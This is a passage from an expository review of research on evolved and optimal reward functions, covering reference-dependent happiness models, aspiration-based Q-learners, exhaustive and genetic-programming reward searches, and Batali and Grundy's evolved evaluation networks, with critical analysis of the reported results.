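where V(y) is the happiness from y fruits, and f₁ and f₂ are the probability densities of the harvest under the better and the worse action. To make this as large as possible, V should be 1 wherever the better action is the likelier source of the harvest and 0 everywhere else. Two equally wide bell curves cross only once, so there is one step, and it lies at the crossing. As the threshold shrinks, the worst action she might still confuse with the best gets closer to it, and the step moves to the average harvest of the best action. In other words, she is happy when she does at least as well as she should expect to do if she chooses well.

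If a rich season raises the averages to 60 and 59 while the step stays at 19.5, both trees make her happy almost every time, and she can no longer tell them apart. The step has to move to about 60. She is then happy about half the time, as she was in the poor season, and whether she is happy on a given day depends on luck.

The step should therefore move with anything that helps predict the harvest. If conditions drift so that last year's harvest is the best forecast of this year's, the forager compares her harvest with last year's. If everyone nearby shares the same weather, her neighbours' average harvest shows how good the year was, and she compares her harvest with that average. When both apply, the reference point is her own last harvest plus the change in her neighbours' average. Suppose she collects 30 fruits every year, and one year her neighbours' average rises from 40 to 50. Her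 reference point rises to 40 and she is disappointed. The next year her neighbours stay at 50, so her reference point falls back to 30 and she is no longer disappointed, although she still collects less than they do.

The best happiness function does not have to be all-or-nothing. If extreme happiness harms the body, the best function can be a smooth S-curve, steepest around the reference point. It also rises more gradually if the forager knows things about her prospects that an inherited function cannot take into account.

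*Hedonic Capital* describes growing evidence that people recover from bad events and get used to good ones. This evidence fits the model but supports it only weakly, because the model was built to explain such facts. Foresight is also a problem for the model, since a forager who knew that a good harvest raises next year's standard might hold back this year to make later success easier. Rayo and Becker suggest that people may be unaware of how far they adapt, or that the standard may depend on what they could have achieved rather than on what they did.

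### Why the forecast should be wrong

Robson and Samuelson extend the model to two periods and find that this lack of awareness is useful. They start from the puzzle that people who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, but Californians are no happier than anyone else. Psychologists distinguish *decision utility*, which guides a choice, from *experienced utility*, which a person gets after making it.

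In the model, an agent makes one choice in each of two periods, and its fitness depends on both choices. Happiness has the same two limits as before. The outcome of the first period changes the best place for the step in the second. Moving the step there helps the agent make the second choice well, but it also cancels the pleasure or pain that the first choice was supposed to bring. In one version of the model, the agent ends up happy half the time whatever it did first, so an agent that foresaw this would have no reason to choose well in the first period.

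An example in the paper shows how much fitness an agent can lose by foreseeing the adjustment. An agent invests an amount x between 0 and 1. Suppose the investment lowers fitness by x² in the first period and, through poorer health, by x² again in the second, but also brings a gain of 2x in the second if the agent uses it well. Total fitness is then 2x − 2x², which is highest at x = ½, where it equals 0.5. An agent that doesn't foresee the adjustment invests this amount. An agent that foresees it knows that its later standard will allow for the early losses, so it considers only the gain of 2x, invests everything, and ends with a fitness of 0.

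On this account, selection favours agents that overestimate how good their choices will make them feel. Robson and Samuelson conclude that people who chose by experienced utility instead would leave fewer descendants, though they add that nobody is morally obliged to maximise fitness. The argument seems best suited to rare decisions such as moving house. A Q-learning agent that repeated the same two periods many times would stop being naive, because its estimates would come to match the rewards it received.

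### Agents that compare and get used to things

In 2022, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested rewards of this kind on simulated learners. Their agents use Q-learning and act at random on a small fraction of steps. At each step the agent gets an objective reward r from the task, and learns from

f = w₁ r + w₂ (r − Q) + w₃ (r − ρ)

The second term compares the outcome with Q, the agent's current estimate for the action it took, so the same food brings less reward as the agent comes to expect it. The third compares the outcome with a fixed *aspiration level* ρ. The researchers searched for the weights, from 0 to 1, and the value of ρ that gave the highest total objective reward over a life. This is the optimal reward problem, with total objective reward as fitness.

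The first worlds are grids with walls, poison, and traps that are hard to leave. Food gives a reward of 1, poison −1, and everything else 0. In one version, the agent can stay on the food once it finds it. In another, eating sends the agent to a random square, so it has to find its way back each time. In a third, the food moves every 1,250 steps, and in the last, the grid grows from 49 squares to 169. The table shows the average objective reward over a life for the best agent of each type.

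| World | Objective reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays, agent stays | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moved after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, agent moved | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

Comparison roughly doubled the score in the second world. In the third, comparison and expectation together more than tripled it. An agent with all three terms scored highest on the large grid, at 134. Results varied widely between runs. In the world with moving food, the two leading agents both had standard deviations above 500, and the lead of 177 between them was modest compared with the gap between either agent and the standard learner.

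Comparison helps because it makes the agent explore. With an aspiration level of 0.95, each empty square brings −0.95, so the agent's estimates for visited squares soon fall below those for unvisited squares, which are still zero. Low estimates also help when the food moves. In a small test world, the estimate for staying on the food settles at 100 for an agent with only the objective reward, at 5 for one that also uses comparison, and at 1.04 for one that uses both comparison and expectation. When the food disappears, the first agent stays on the empty square for a long time while its estimate falls, and the third leaves soonest.

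On a simplified version of the large grid, comparison could lead to something like an aversion to food. Eating sent the agent back to the start, and the squares there became more unpleasant with every visit. One agent ended up taking three steps to reach food right beside it. The expectation term prevents this, because an agent that already expects the worst from a square is pleasantly surprised to get nothing. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through life also prevented it.

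Dubey and colleagues treat f as a rough measure of the agent's momentary happiness, though they acknowledge that this is simplistic. The most successful agents were usually somewhat unhappy by that measure. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be content on any empty square and would probably never find the food.

The agents also faced bandit problems with ten options. When all ten were nearly equally good, comparison did not increase objective reward (4,786 against 4,792 without it), and the agents stayed dissatisfied throughout their lives. When the payoffs drifted constantly, the best agent was one whose aspiration level rose at every step. This agent collected 34,609, against 32,220 for the standard learner, but its happiness kept falling. In a bandit problem with fixed payoffs, however, a standard algorithm that favours options it is still uncertain about outperformed all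 the agents that used comparison. Some of the benefit of comparison therefore comes from the basic learner's poor exploration.

These experiments don't test the mechanism in Rayo and Becker's proof. The simulated agents' rewards have no upper or lower limit, and the agents can tell any two estimates apart, however close. The designer also supplies the aspiration level, so the agents never compare themselves with one another.

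The expectation term is equivalent to a change in discounting. Rearranging the update rule shows that an agent with weight w₂ on expectation learns exactly like an agent without that term and with a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂), apart from a rescaling of rewards and learning rate. When the food moved, the w₂ that worked best alongside comparison was 0.1, which lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9. An animal could therefore behave the same way by caring less about the distant future, without getting used to anything.

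Optimistic starting estimates can also replace a fixed aspiration level, ρ. Subtracting ρ at every step is a potential-based bonus with the same potential, ρ/(1 − γ), in every state, so Wiewiora's theorem applies. With ρ at 0.9 and γ at 0.99, an agent that learns from the objective reward alone, but whose estimates all start at 90, makes the same choices as the comparing agent, given the same random draws. It does so even though the comparing agent receives −0.9 on an empty square and the optimistic one receives 0. This result conflicts with the conclusion Dubey and colleagues draw from a supplementary test, that comparison is more than a matter of starting with optimistic estimates.

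## Searching every reward function in a small world

In a small enough world, a computer can find the best reward function by trying every candidate on a list, so nobody has to derive it from assumptions. Singh and colleagues did this for two simulated worlds in 2009, then returned to one of them in 2010 and published the rewards that performed best.

### Two boxes

Barriers split a grid of 36 squares into four rooms of nine, with gaps for the agent to pass through. Two boxes sit in different corners of the grid, which allows six arrangements. The arrangement varies from life to life but stays fixed within each one. The agent can open a box, eat, or try to move in one of four directions, though moves sometimes fail.

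A closed box contains prey. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, by which time the prey has escaped. The agent therefore has to eat on the step right after it opens the box. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and satiates the agent for one step. At each step, an open box closes with probability 0.1 and contains prey again.

The agent is a Q-learner whose estimates all start within 0.001 of zero. It senses its position, its hunger, any food on its square and the state of both boxes, even from across the grid. The reward function depends only on hunger and the state of the boxes, which can combine in seven ways, and it gives each combination a number between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 such functions. That is fewer than five values per combination on average, so the search covered every reward function only within a coarse set of values.

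They averaged each function's fitness over 200 sampled environments. They tried several learning rates and rates of random action and kept each function's best result, so that no function scored poorly just because the learner's settings didn't suit it. With lives of 10,000 steps, this takes more than 100 billion steps for each setting.

In the *constant* condition, the boxes hold food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the *step* condition, a life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first half. For each condition, the table gives the best reward function overall and the best one that distinguishes only between satiated and hungry.

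| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
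| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

### Why opening a box earns a reward

In the constant condition, the best function gives a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. A newborn agent beside a closed box has six possible actions. If it picks at random, it opens the box one time in six, but it opens the box and then eats only one time in 36. An agent rewarded only for meals learns nothing useful from the openings that it doesn't follow by eating. An agent also rewarded for opening learns the way to the boxes sooner, and so reaches the one situation in which a meal is a single step away. Singh and colleagues note that a simple fitness-based reward would eventually do just as well if the agent had long enough to learn, but these agents' lives are too short.

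The function also favours using both boxes. Opening a box and eating from it earns 0.9 if the other box is open and 0.4 if it is closed. Agents with the best function ran back and forth between the boxes, while agents with the best fitness-based function mostly stayed near one of them and waited for it to close.

If the reward for opening boxes is too large, agents miss meals. Under some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time than under the best function, but they didn't stop to eat. Suppose an agent can open a box every eight steps and earns a reward of 1 each time. Eating lengthens the cycle to nine steps, so it raises the agent's reward per step only if a meal earns more than 1/8. If a meal earns less than that, the agent gets more reward by leaving the food and hurrying to the next box.

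The small negative reward for hunger matters because it makes the agent explore. It looks like a discomfort that drives the agent to eat, but the difference between 0.7 and 0 would be enough for that. At −0.005 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, endless hunger is worth −0.5, so starting estimates near zero are optimistic and, like a high aspiration level, lead the agent to try new actions. If the reward for hunger is exactly 0, nothing pushes the agent towards untried actions before its first meal. Reward functions with 0 for hunger did much worse, although they favour the same behaviour in the long run.

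In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) reran the boxes world in 30 sampled environments with a different learning rule. Agents using the best reward function from the exhaustive search ate 13,374 meals, 13% more than the 11,847 eaten with a handmade fitness-based function. These appear to be totals over the 30 lives, or about 446 and 395 meals per life. A reward function that Dabney and Barto had tuned to their own learner did slightly better, with 13,833 meals, but it led to very quick success in some arrangements and little in others.

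### Ten thousand steps without food

In the step condition, nothing the agent does in the first half of its life can raise its fitness. Singh and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of development, in which a young animal plays before anything important depends on its behavior. Play has no downside for this agent, though they acknowledge that in general it could risk physical harm.

The best function gives −0.05 for every hungry step, or −0.01 if a box is half-open, so the agent never receives a positive reward in those 10,000 steps. Q-learning responds to differences between rewards, so the agent still spends the time running between the boxes and opening them. When food appears, it has already learned to reach and open the boxes, and its fitness then rises at a nearly constant rate. The agent with the best fitness-based reward starts slowly and speeds up, because it can't learn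 that opening boxes leads to food until food appears. By then it has probably also lost its optimism, since 10,000 steps at −0.01 will have lowered its value estimates almost everywhere it goes.

Singh and colleagues expected the intrinsic reward to be more striking in this condition. The behaviour is more striking, but a hungry agent gets only 0.04 more reward for a half-open box than in other situations, compared with at least 0.11 more in the constant condition. Perhaps a small difference is enough when there are no meals to compete with it, and a larger one would distract the agent once meals are available.

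A potential-based bonus would be less reliable here, because it might wear off before the food appeared.

### Is it worth running between the boxes?

Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability so that using both boxes would be better in most arrangements. An open box takes 10 steps to close on average, which is longer than the average trip between boxes. Dabney and Barto disagree and conclude that the agent should stay at the nearby box. They list routes of 5, 7, 10 and 15 steps, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6, and calculate a 0.684 probability that the nearby box would close before the agent could reach the other one.

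Their own formula gives about 0.57, and it doesn't account for the box left behind refilling while the agent is away. If moves never failed, an agent that stayed at one box would eat every 12 steps on average. One that alternated between boxes, waiting where necessary, would eat about every 9.5 steps on the shortest route, every 11 on the next, and every 13 and 17 on the two longest. Alternating is thus better in half of the lives and worse in the other half, and averaged over all arrangements it brings in only about 3% more food. Failed moves would reduce that gain. The best reward function's advantage probably comes more from faster learning than from encouraging the agent to use two boxes.

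### Hunger and thirst

In the 2009 paper's other world, the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. The grid is the same, with food always available in one corner and water in another. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Eating removes hunger for one step, and fitness rises by 1 for each step on which the agent is not hungry.

Some arrangements are much harder than others. If the routes between corners have the lengths Dabney and Barto report, the effect of a drink lasts through the shortest walk to the food about 59% of the time and through the longest about 21% of the time.

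Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being neither, and 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry. A hungry agent was therefore penalised 0.04 for also being thirsty. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst in hungry agents. Fitness was highest at a penalty of 0.04, and the useful range was narrow. Other functions kept the agent free of thirst for far more of its life, but they rewarded this so highly that it ate too rarely.

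The value of 1.0 for being thirsty after a meal is mostly arbitrary and doesn't mean that the agent should like thirst. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst then returns with a one-in-ten chance at each step, whatever the agent does. The two values for a fed agent therefore average 0.55 per meal, and a flat 0.55 in both cases would favour the same behaviour. A search for the highest fitness leaves such details almost to chance, so not every number in a winning reward function has a purpose.

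### A planner that needs another kind of push

The second experiment in the 2010 paper uses the bird that cannot see the worm until reaching it and ate almost nothing with the fitness-based reward. In the boxes world, a small penalty for hunger made a fitness-based reward much more effective. The same penalty would not help the bird, because it recalculates its plans at every step from its model of the world and has no starting estimates that could be optimistic. It makes exactly the same plans under every fitness-based reward.

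The search was also simpler because multiplying the weights for eating and novelty by the same positive number doesn't change the bird's plans. Singh and colleagues therefore had to search only over the ratio of the weights and their signs. They separately tested setting both weights to zero, which makes the bird move at random.

With the best weights, the bird explores systematically, like a person who follows each passage of a maze to its end before trying the next. The reward for eating still has to be positive, or the bird would eat a worm only because it had not tried eating there lately. Both learners need to explore, but this one needs a lasting reward for novelty, whereas a penalty for hunger is enough for the other.

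### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward as a matter of degree

Singh and colleagues conclude from these experiments that no sharp feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Barto and colleagues describe a continuum based on how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to evolutionary success, with eating near one end and play near the other. The search sets the values for eating, opening a box and being thirsty in the same way, according to how the whole set of values affects fitness.

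This seems right about where rewards come from. But a reward's place on the continuum depends on how directly the rewarded thing affects fitness, not on how strong the reward is. Novelty affects fitness less directly than eating does, yet it has far more weight in the bird's best reward function.

The same view could explain why curiosity and surprise, the standard examples of intrinsic motivation, depend so much on what goes on inside the animal. Corridors and boxes vary between environments, but the agent has its own memory and senses in all of them. Selection can therefore rely on a signal such as "not tried recently" wherever the agent is born. Singh and colleagues do not define intrinsic motivation by this dependence on internal signals, which would exclude the reward for opening boxes because it depends on objects outside the agent.

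Their results also qualify a rule from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, that a reward should specify what a robot should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues still think this is good advice for designers who choose rewards by intuition, because agents often learn to collect rewards for subgoals and never reach the goal. But a reward for opening boxes is a reward for one way of getting food, and agents eat more meals with it when an extensive search has set its size.

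### Breeding reward functions as programs

The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of things a reward can depend on and the number of values it can take. If each of seven combinations had ten possible values instead of about five, there would be ten million functions to test. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exhaustive search with *genetic programming*, which keeps the computer programs that do well and varies them to make the next generation. Each program computes a reward from facts about the agent's state.

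In the world of hunger and thirst, the best program that used only these two facts did better than the function from the exhaustive search, because it could use any number, not just those on the grid. A program that could also use the agent's position did slightly better again. Position is still informative even though food and water move from life to life, because they are always in corners and the walls never move. Adding position also made the search space much larger, and the search progressed more slowly for about ten generations before overtaking the one with two inputs.

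Niekum also added two or four inputs that were random whole numbers from 0 to 4. These slowed progress relatively little, which suggests that selection can find the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, at least when the irrelevant ones are pure noise. An animal's senses pose a harder problem, because many things it perceives occur alongside food without leading to it.

*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) identifies such a search as especially useful when environments differ between lives, when they change within a life, and when lives are short. According to W. Langdon's notes on the paper, the gain was statistically significant but seemed slight in a world that stayed the same, and was larger in changing worlds and for short-lived agents. This fits the argument that a reward other than fitness makes up for an agent's limits, because a learner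 with plenty of time in a stable world has less to make up for.

### How much depends on the set-up

Because the search was exhaustive, no other function on the list does better for that learner in those worlds, apart from sampling error. The reward for opening boxes therefore can't be the result of a search that got stuck at a local optimum. It is less certain how far this result extends to other learners, worlds or reward functions.

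How well a reward function works depends heavily on the learner. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions in a version of the hunger and thirst world with lives of 200 steps. They changed the Q-learner's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and 0.5, changed its learning rate, and tried three other learning algorithms. Some functions that worked well in one case worked badly in another, and the rankings of the functions were largely uncorrelated. Noise may account for part of this, since most results were averages of only ten runs. The mismatch is a reason for engineers to be wary of reusing a reward function with another program. It is less of a problem for evolution, because an animal inherits its way of learning together with its rewards, and selection can fit one to the other. But the reward sizes in the boxes table come from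 one Q-learner, so they are poor evidence about how strongly an animal with a different way of learning should like to handle objects.

The choice of features that the reward can depend on matters even more. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on the state of the boxes so that it could encourage play with them. Without that feature, no function on the list could have rewarded opening a box, however useful that would have been. As with the bird's novelty bonus, people chose which features could affect the reward, and the search only set how much each one did. Genetic programming loosens this limit a little because a program can combine its inputs in new ways, but Niekum still chose the inputs.

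A complete search also doesn't show that evolution would reach the same result. It tests every function, however badly similar functions do, whereas selection works on variants of what a population already has. Dabney and Barto improved their reward functions in small steps and found many local peaks, where every small change makes the function worse although a better one exists further away. Niekum's programs show that a breeding population can get past such peaks in one small world. A population also needs some differences in fitness to begin with. Dabney and Barto found that in the world of hunger and thirst, an agent with a completely random reward function was very unlikely to eat at all in a reasonable time, and agents that never eat don't differ in fitness, so selection can't favor any of them.

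## Breeding evaluation networks against a hidden fitness score

In the boxes world, Singh and colleagues decided that the reward could depend on hunger and on the state of the boxes, so the search only had to set the reward values. Natural selection also has to find which conditions to reward, because nothing in the physical world marks them as good or bad for reproduction. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) simulated this harder problem. Each agent was scored for fitness but never saw its score. It had to learn using an inherited evaluation network, whose connections were random in the first generation.

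Batali and Grundy wanted to fill a gap in the theory of the Baldwin effect. In 1896 James Mark Baldwin took it as a fact of physiology that animals repeat what benefits them and stop what harms them. But an animal can do this only if it can tell benefit from harm. If it learns to tell them apart, another evaluation must guide that learning, so at least one evaluation must be inborn to avoid an infinite regress. Earlier simulations had not modeled how an animal tells benefit from harm. In the best known, by Hinton and Nowlan, the experimenters' program determined when learning had succeeded.

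### Three worlds with sixteen states

Each of Batali and Grundy's worlds has sixteen states, numbered 0 to 15, and four actions, numbered 0 to 3. The agent receives the number of its current state as four binary digits, so state 12 appears as 1100. Each action it picks leads to a new state, whose fitness (−1, 0 or +1) is added to a hidden total. Batali and Grundy did not distinguish the agent's body from its surroundings, because doing so would hint at which facts matter for fitness.

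In the world called *count-flip*, each action flips one of the four digits. States with two 1s have a fitness of +1, states with three or four 1s have −1, and the rest have 0. In *mod-inc*, an action adds its own number to the number of the state, starting again from 0 after 15, and fitness runs through −1, 0 and +1 in turn as the numbers rise. In *small-world*, action a in state e leads to state

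e + ((e + a) mod 3) + 1

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3, and the count again restarts after 15. Multiples of 4 have a fitness of +1, numbers one above a multiple of 4 have −1, and all others have 0.

Batali and Grundy measured how hard each world is in three ways. *Fitness difficulty* is low if similar states have similar fitness. It is

√( average over pairs of states of [ (F(i) − F(j)) / H(i, j) ]² )

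where F(i) is the fitness of state i and H(i, j) is the number of binary digits in which i and j differ. *Physics difficulty* is the average number of digits by which the results of two actions in the same state differ. *Action difficulty* is the typical difference in fitness between those results, so it is high where a wrong choice costs a lot.

| Difficulty | Small-world | Count-flip | Mod-inc |
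|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Physics | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Action | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

(Batali and Grundy count each pair once but divide by twice the number of pairs. This lowers every figure in a row by the same factor, so it doesn't affect comparisons between worlds.)

### Six kinds of agent

The agents choose actions in one of three ways. Each has an innate version, which stays fixed during an agent's life, and a version that learns.

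A *direct* agent has a network that takes in the state and outputs an action. In the learning version, an evaluation network scores the state that the action led to. If the score is above 0.5, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action in that state. If not, it becomes more likely to take the opposite action (both binary digits flipped), but it learns from such failures at a tenth of the rate.

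A *rating* agent has a network that gives a number to each possible action in the current state, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. The learning version trains this network to predict the score that the evaluation network will give the resulting state.

A *forecasting* agent uses a world model to predict the next state for each action. An evaluation network scores these predicted states, and the agent picks the action whose predicted state scores best. In the learning version, the agent corrects the model by comparing its predictions with what happens. The evaluation network here guides the agent's choices but doesn't train anything, so it works more like an inborn taste than a reward signal.

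Evaluation networks stayed fixed for life, and learning agents acted partly at random until they had learned clear preferences. Each population had 60 agents. After every generation, a quarter of the new population received exact copies of randomly chosen agents' inherited connections. The rest inherited connections from parents drawn in proportion to fitness, with each connection changed by a small random amount. No agent inherited what a parent had learned. Batali and Grundy repeated this process for several hundred generations, with ten runs for each combination of world and agent.

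Innate agents met each state once, and learning agents met each one 100 or 500 times. Fitness was averaged over all of an agent's actions, so mistakes made while learning lowered it.

### Where learning helped

The table gives average fitness in generation 200.

| Agent | Count-flip | Mod-inc | Small-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, innate | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Direct, 100 rounds of learning | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
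| Direct, 500 rounds | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Rating, innate | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Rating, 100 rounds | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Rating, 500 rounds | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Forecasting, innate | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Forecasting, 100 rounds | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Forecasting, 500 rounds | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Batali and Grundy evidently rescaled these scores. Every action in count-flip flips one digit, so a state with two 1s can occur at most every other step, and no agent could average more than 0.5. The scores are therefore safer for comparing agents within a world than for comparing worlds.

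Learning reliably helped only in small-world, and even there it made no significant difference to rating agents. In count-flip and mod-inc, rating agents with 500 rounds of learning did significantly worse than innate ones.

Batali and Grundy explain the difference between worlds by how learning splits the problem into two tasks. An innate agent needs an inborn rule that links every state to the right action, which requires combining where each action leads with which states are worth reaching. With learning, selection only has to produce an evaluator that judges states, and each agent learns what its actions do. This helps if the two tasks are easier separately than together. Small-world has the lowest fitness difficulty and physics difficulty of the three worlds, while its action difficulty lies between those of the other two. In count-flip and mod-inc, both separate tasks are hard. The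 explanation is plausible, but they derived it from the same three worlds that it explains.

These worlds stay the same from one life to the next, so an inborn rule could in principle govern all behavior without learning. In small-world, learning helps because selection finds a useful evaluator sooner than it finds the whole rule. Barto, Singh and Lewis suggested a different reason for an inherited reward, one that depends on differences between environments.

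The populations in small-world also showed the Baldwin effect. Learning did not help the first generation, whose evaluators were random, but by generation 20 it improved performance. By generation 400, newborn rating agents outperformed generation 20 agents that had learned for 100 rounds. Once most agents have a fairly good evaluator, those born closer to the right behaviour lose less fitness while they learn.

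Inborn behaviour can also weaken selection on the evaluator. In further runs, Batali and Grundy let agents inherit only the evaluation network and gave the other network random connections at birth. Fitness fell, and it fell most for rating agents. But the rating agents' evaluators matched fitness better than in the normal runs, since learning was now the agents' only way to improve.

### An evaluator that overrates state 14

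Even in small-world, the evaluators never matched fitness closely. For direct agents, the correlation between the evaluator's output and fitness (1 would be perfect agreement) rose to 0.6 by generation 50 and levelled off just above 0.7. It reached about 0.25 in count-flip and 0.4 in mod-inc, and 500 rounds of learning did not raise it further.

Batali and Grundy examined one direct agent from generation 200 in small-world. In state 12, action 1 leads to state 14 and action 2 leads to state 15, both of which have a fitness of 0. Actions 0 and 3 lead to state 13, which has a fitness of −1, so the agent can't gain fitness from state 12 but can avoid losing it. At birth it usually chooses action 0, which is harmful.

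Its evaluator gives state 13 a score of 0.005, so action 0 counts as a failure and the agent shifts towards the opposite action, 3. Action 3 also leads to state 13, so the agent shifts back towards action 0. As its choice becomes less certain, it sometimes tries action 1, which leads to state 14. The evaluator gives state 14 a score of 0.745, far too high for a neutral state, and the agent learns ten times as fast from this success as from failures. After 100 rounds it chooses action 1 almost every time.

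An evaluator that rated only states with a fitness of +1 above 0.5 would not help the agent learn what to do in state 12. All four actions would count as failures, and each failure would push the agent towards the opposite action, so it would keep choosing more or less at random and land in state 13 about half the time. The learning rule treats every outcome as either a success or a failure, so it can distinguish a neutral outcome from a harmful one only if the evaluator puts them on opposite sides of 0.5, which it does by overrating state 14.

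The same agent also loses fitness because of its evaluator's errors. In state 11 it could reach state 12, which has a fitness of +1, but it settles for state 14 because that state's score of 0.745 already counts as a success. In state 7 it goes to state 10, a neutral state with a score of 1.000, although state 8 was available. The total fitness of its most likely choices across all sixteen states is 1 at birth and 10 after learning, out of a possible 12. It loses the other two points in states 7 and 11.

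Except for state 6, the evaluator gives every even-numbered state a high score and every odd-numbered state a low one. In small-world, even states have a fitness of +1 or 0 and odd states have 0 or −1, so this rule is a fair guide, and a network can follow it using a single binary digit. A pure even-or-odd rule has a correlation of 0.71 with fitness, which is almost exactly where the populations levelled off.

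This raises some doubt about why the distortion evolved. Batali and Grundy argue that a distorted evaluator has advantages over an accurate one, because it keeps agents out of harmful states and lets them concentrate on learning about a few states. State 12 shows that the first advantage is real for direct agents. But a rating agent learns from the exact score, so it could tell neutral from harmful states if they scored 0.5 and 0. Yet a rating agent from the same world evolved nearly the same evaluator, which gave about 0.9 or more to every even state except 6 and almost 0 to every odd one. This may be partly because a one-digit rule evolves easily and refining it adds little benefit. A run in which the evaluator gave out the true fitness would help settle this, but Batali and Grundy do not report one. Their results therefore show that a distorted evaluator can be good enough and that particular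 errors can help, but not that such an evaluator outperforms a fitness-based reward.

### World models with matching errors

The forecasting agents' models were also inaccurate, even though the agents trained them directly on what happened. The models' errors grew slightly over the generations while fitness rose.

In one such agent from small-world, the model inherited a strong tendency to predict a 1 as the first digit of the next state, whatever the agent did. After training, it also nearly always predicted a 0 as the second digit, so it predicted only states 8 to 11. Its failure to track the first two digits made no difference to fitness, which depends only on the last two in small-world. In the published predictions for the first four states, the last two digits are right in ten cases out of sixteen.

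The evaluator had adapted to this model. It gave relatively high scores only to states 8 and 12, about 0.2 each, and the model never predicted 12. In state 1, the model predicted that action 1 would lead to state 8, which got the highest score, so the agent took that action. The action actually led to state 4, which has a fitness of +1. The pair still made mistakes. In state 2, the model predicted state 8 for three of the four actions, and one of those leads to state 5, which has a fitness of −1.

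Batali and Grundy trace the errors to the early generations. While the evaluators are still poor, an accurate model has no advantage, because an accurate prediction that is scored wrongly leads to a bad choice. Selection favours models whose errors happen to offset those of the evaluators. Later evaluators always receive distorted predictions, so selection favours evaluators that work well with those predictions over accurate evaluators. The evaluator's scores are therefore hard to interpret without the model. From the scores alone, the agent would seem to dislike state 4, which scores 0.0016, yet it reliably goes there from state 1.

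### Signals that teach instead of judging

Batali and Grundy call any generalisation from three small worlds provisional. Evaluation is also unusually easy in these worlds. The agent sees the whole state, nothing happens by chance apart from its own choices, and every action helps or harms the agent on the next step, so an evaluator never has to reward an action for its later effects. The researchers also gave each learning agent an evaluation network already connected to its learning or its choices. Selection could make this network useful or leave it nearly useless, as it did for rating agents with 100 rounds of learning in count-flip, but it could not create or remove the network.

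Other simulations also build in a place for an internal signal, but differ in what the agent senses and how the signal works. In 1991 Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller published a simulation of creatures that live in one of two underwater feeding patches and decide whether to eat what floats by. As *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (Le, 2019) describes it, food and poison are red or green, and a creature gets no feedback about which is which. It has to rely on an inherited response to some other cue, such as smell. It can then learn the colours by Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between parts of a network that are active together. Evolution and learning combined did better than either alone.

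Todd and Miller's creatures had networks of only three nodes, and Batali and Grundy point out that the task closely suited this design. They also report that the creatures' use of the internal signal followed a U-shaped curve as the signal's accuracy increased. Accuracy can matter in more than one way, because a creature with a perfectly reliable signal could act on it without needing to learn the colours.

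In 1993, Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi used networks that produced a *teaching signal*, which specifies what the agent should have done, whereas an evaluation network judges what it did. Each agent searched for food on a grid and sensed the direction and distance of the nearest item. One set of outputs moved the agent, and another set supplied the target for those movements. The connections to the second set were inherited, and learning did not change them. After every step, the agent adjusted its movement outputs towards the target.

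These self-teaching agents found more food than agents with fixed networks. But Williams and Bounds analysed a similar task in the same year and found that simpler networks did better, according to Robinson and Bullinaria's *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*. Robinson and Bullinaria then tested when self-teaching helps. Their agents lived through summers with plenty of food and winters with none, and had to bury food in summer to survive. Agents that could sense the season and their own energy gained nothing from self-teaching. Without those senses, fixed agents ate whatever they found and survived for about 410 days, while self-teaching agents survived for about 450. The self-teaching agents buried food at first and ate it later, so their changing connections served as a crude clock. When each connection could evolve its own learning rate, agents switched back and forth between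 burying and eating over many years and regularly reached the limit of 5,000 days.

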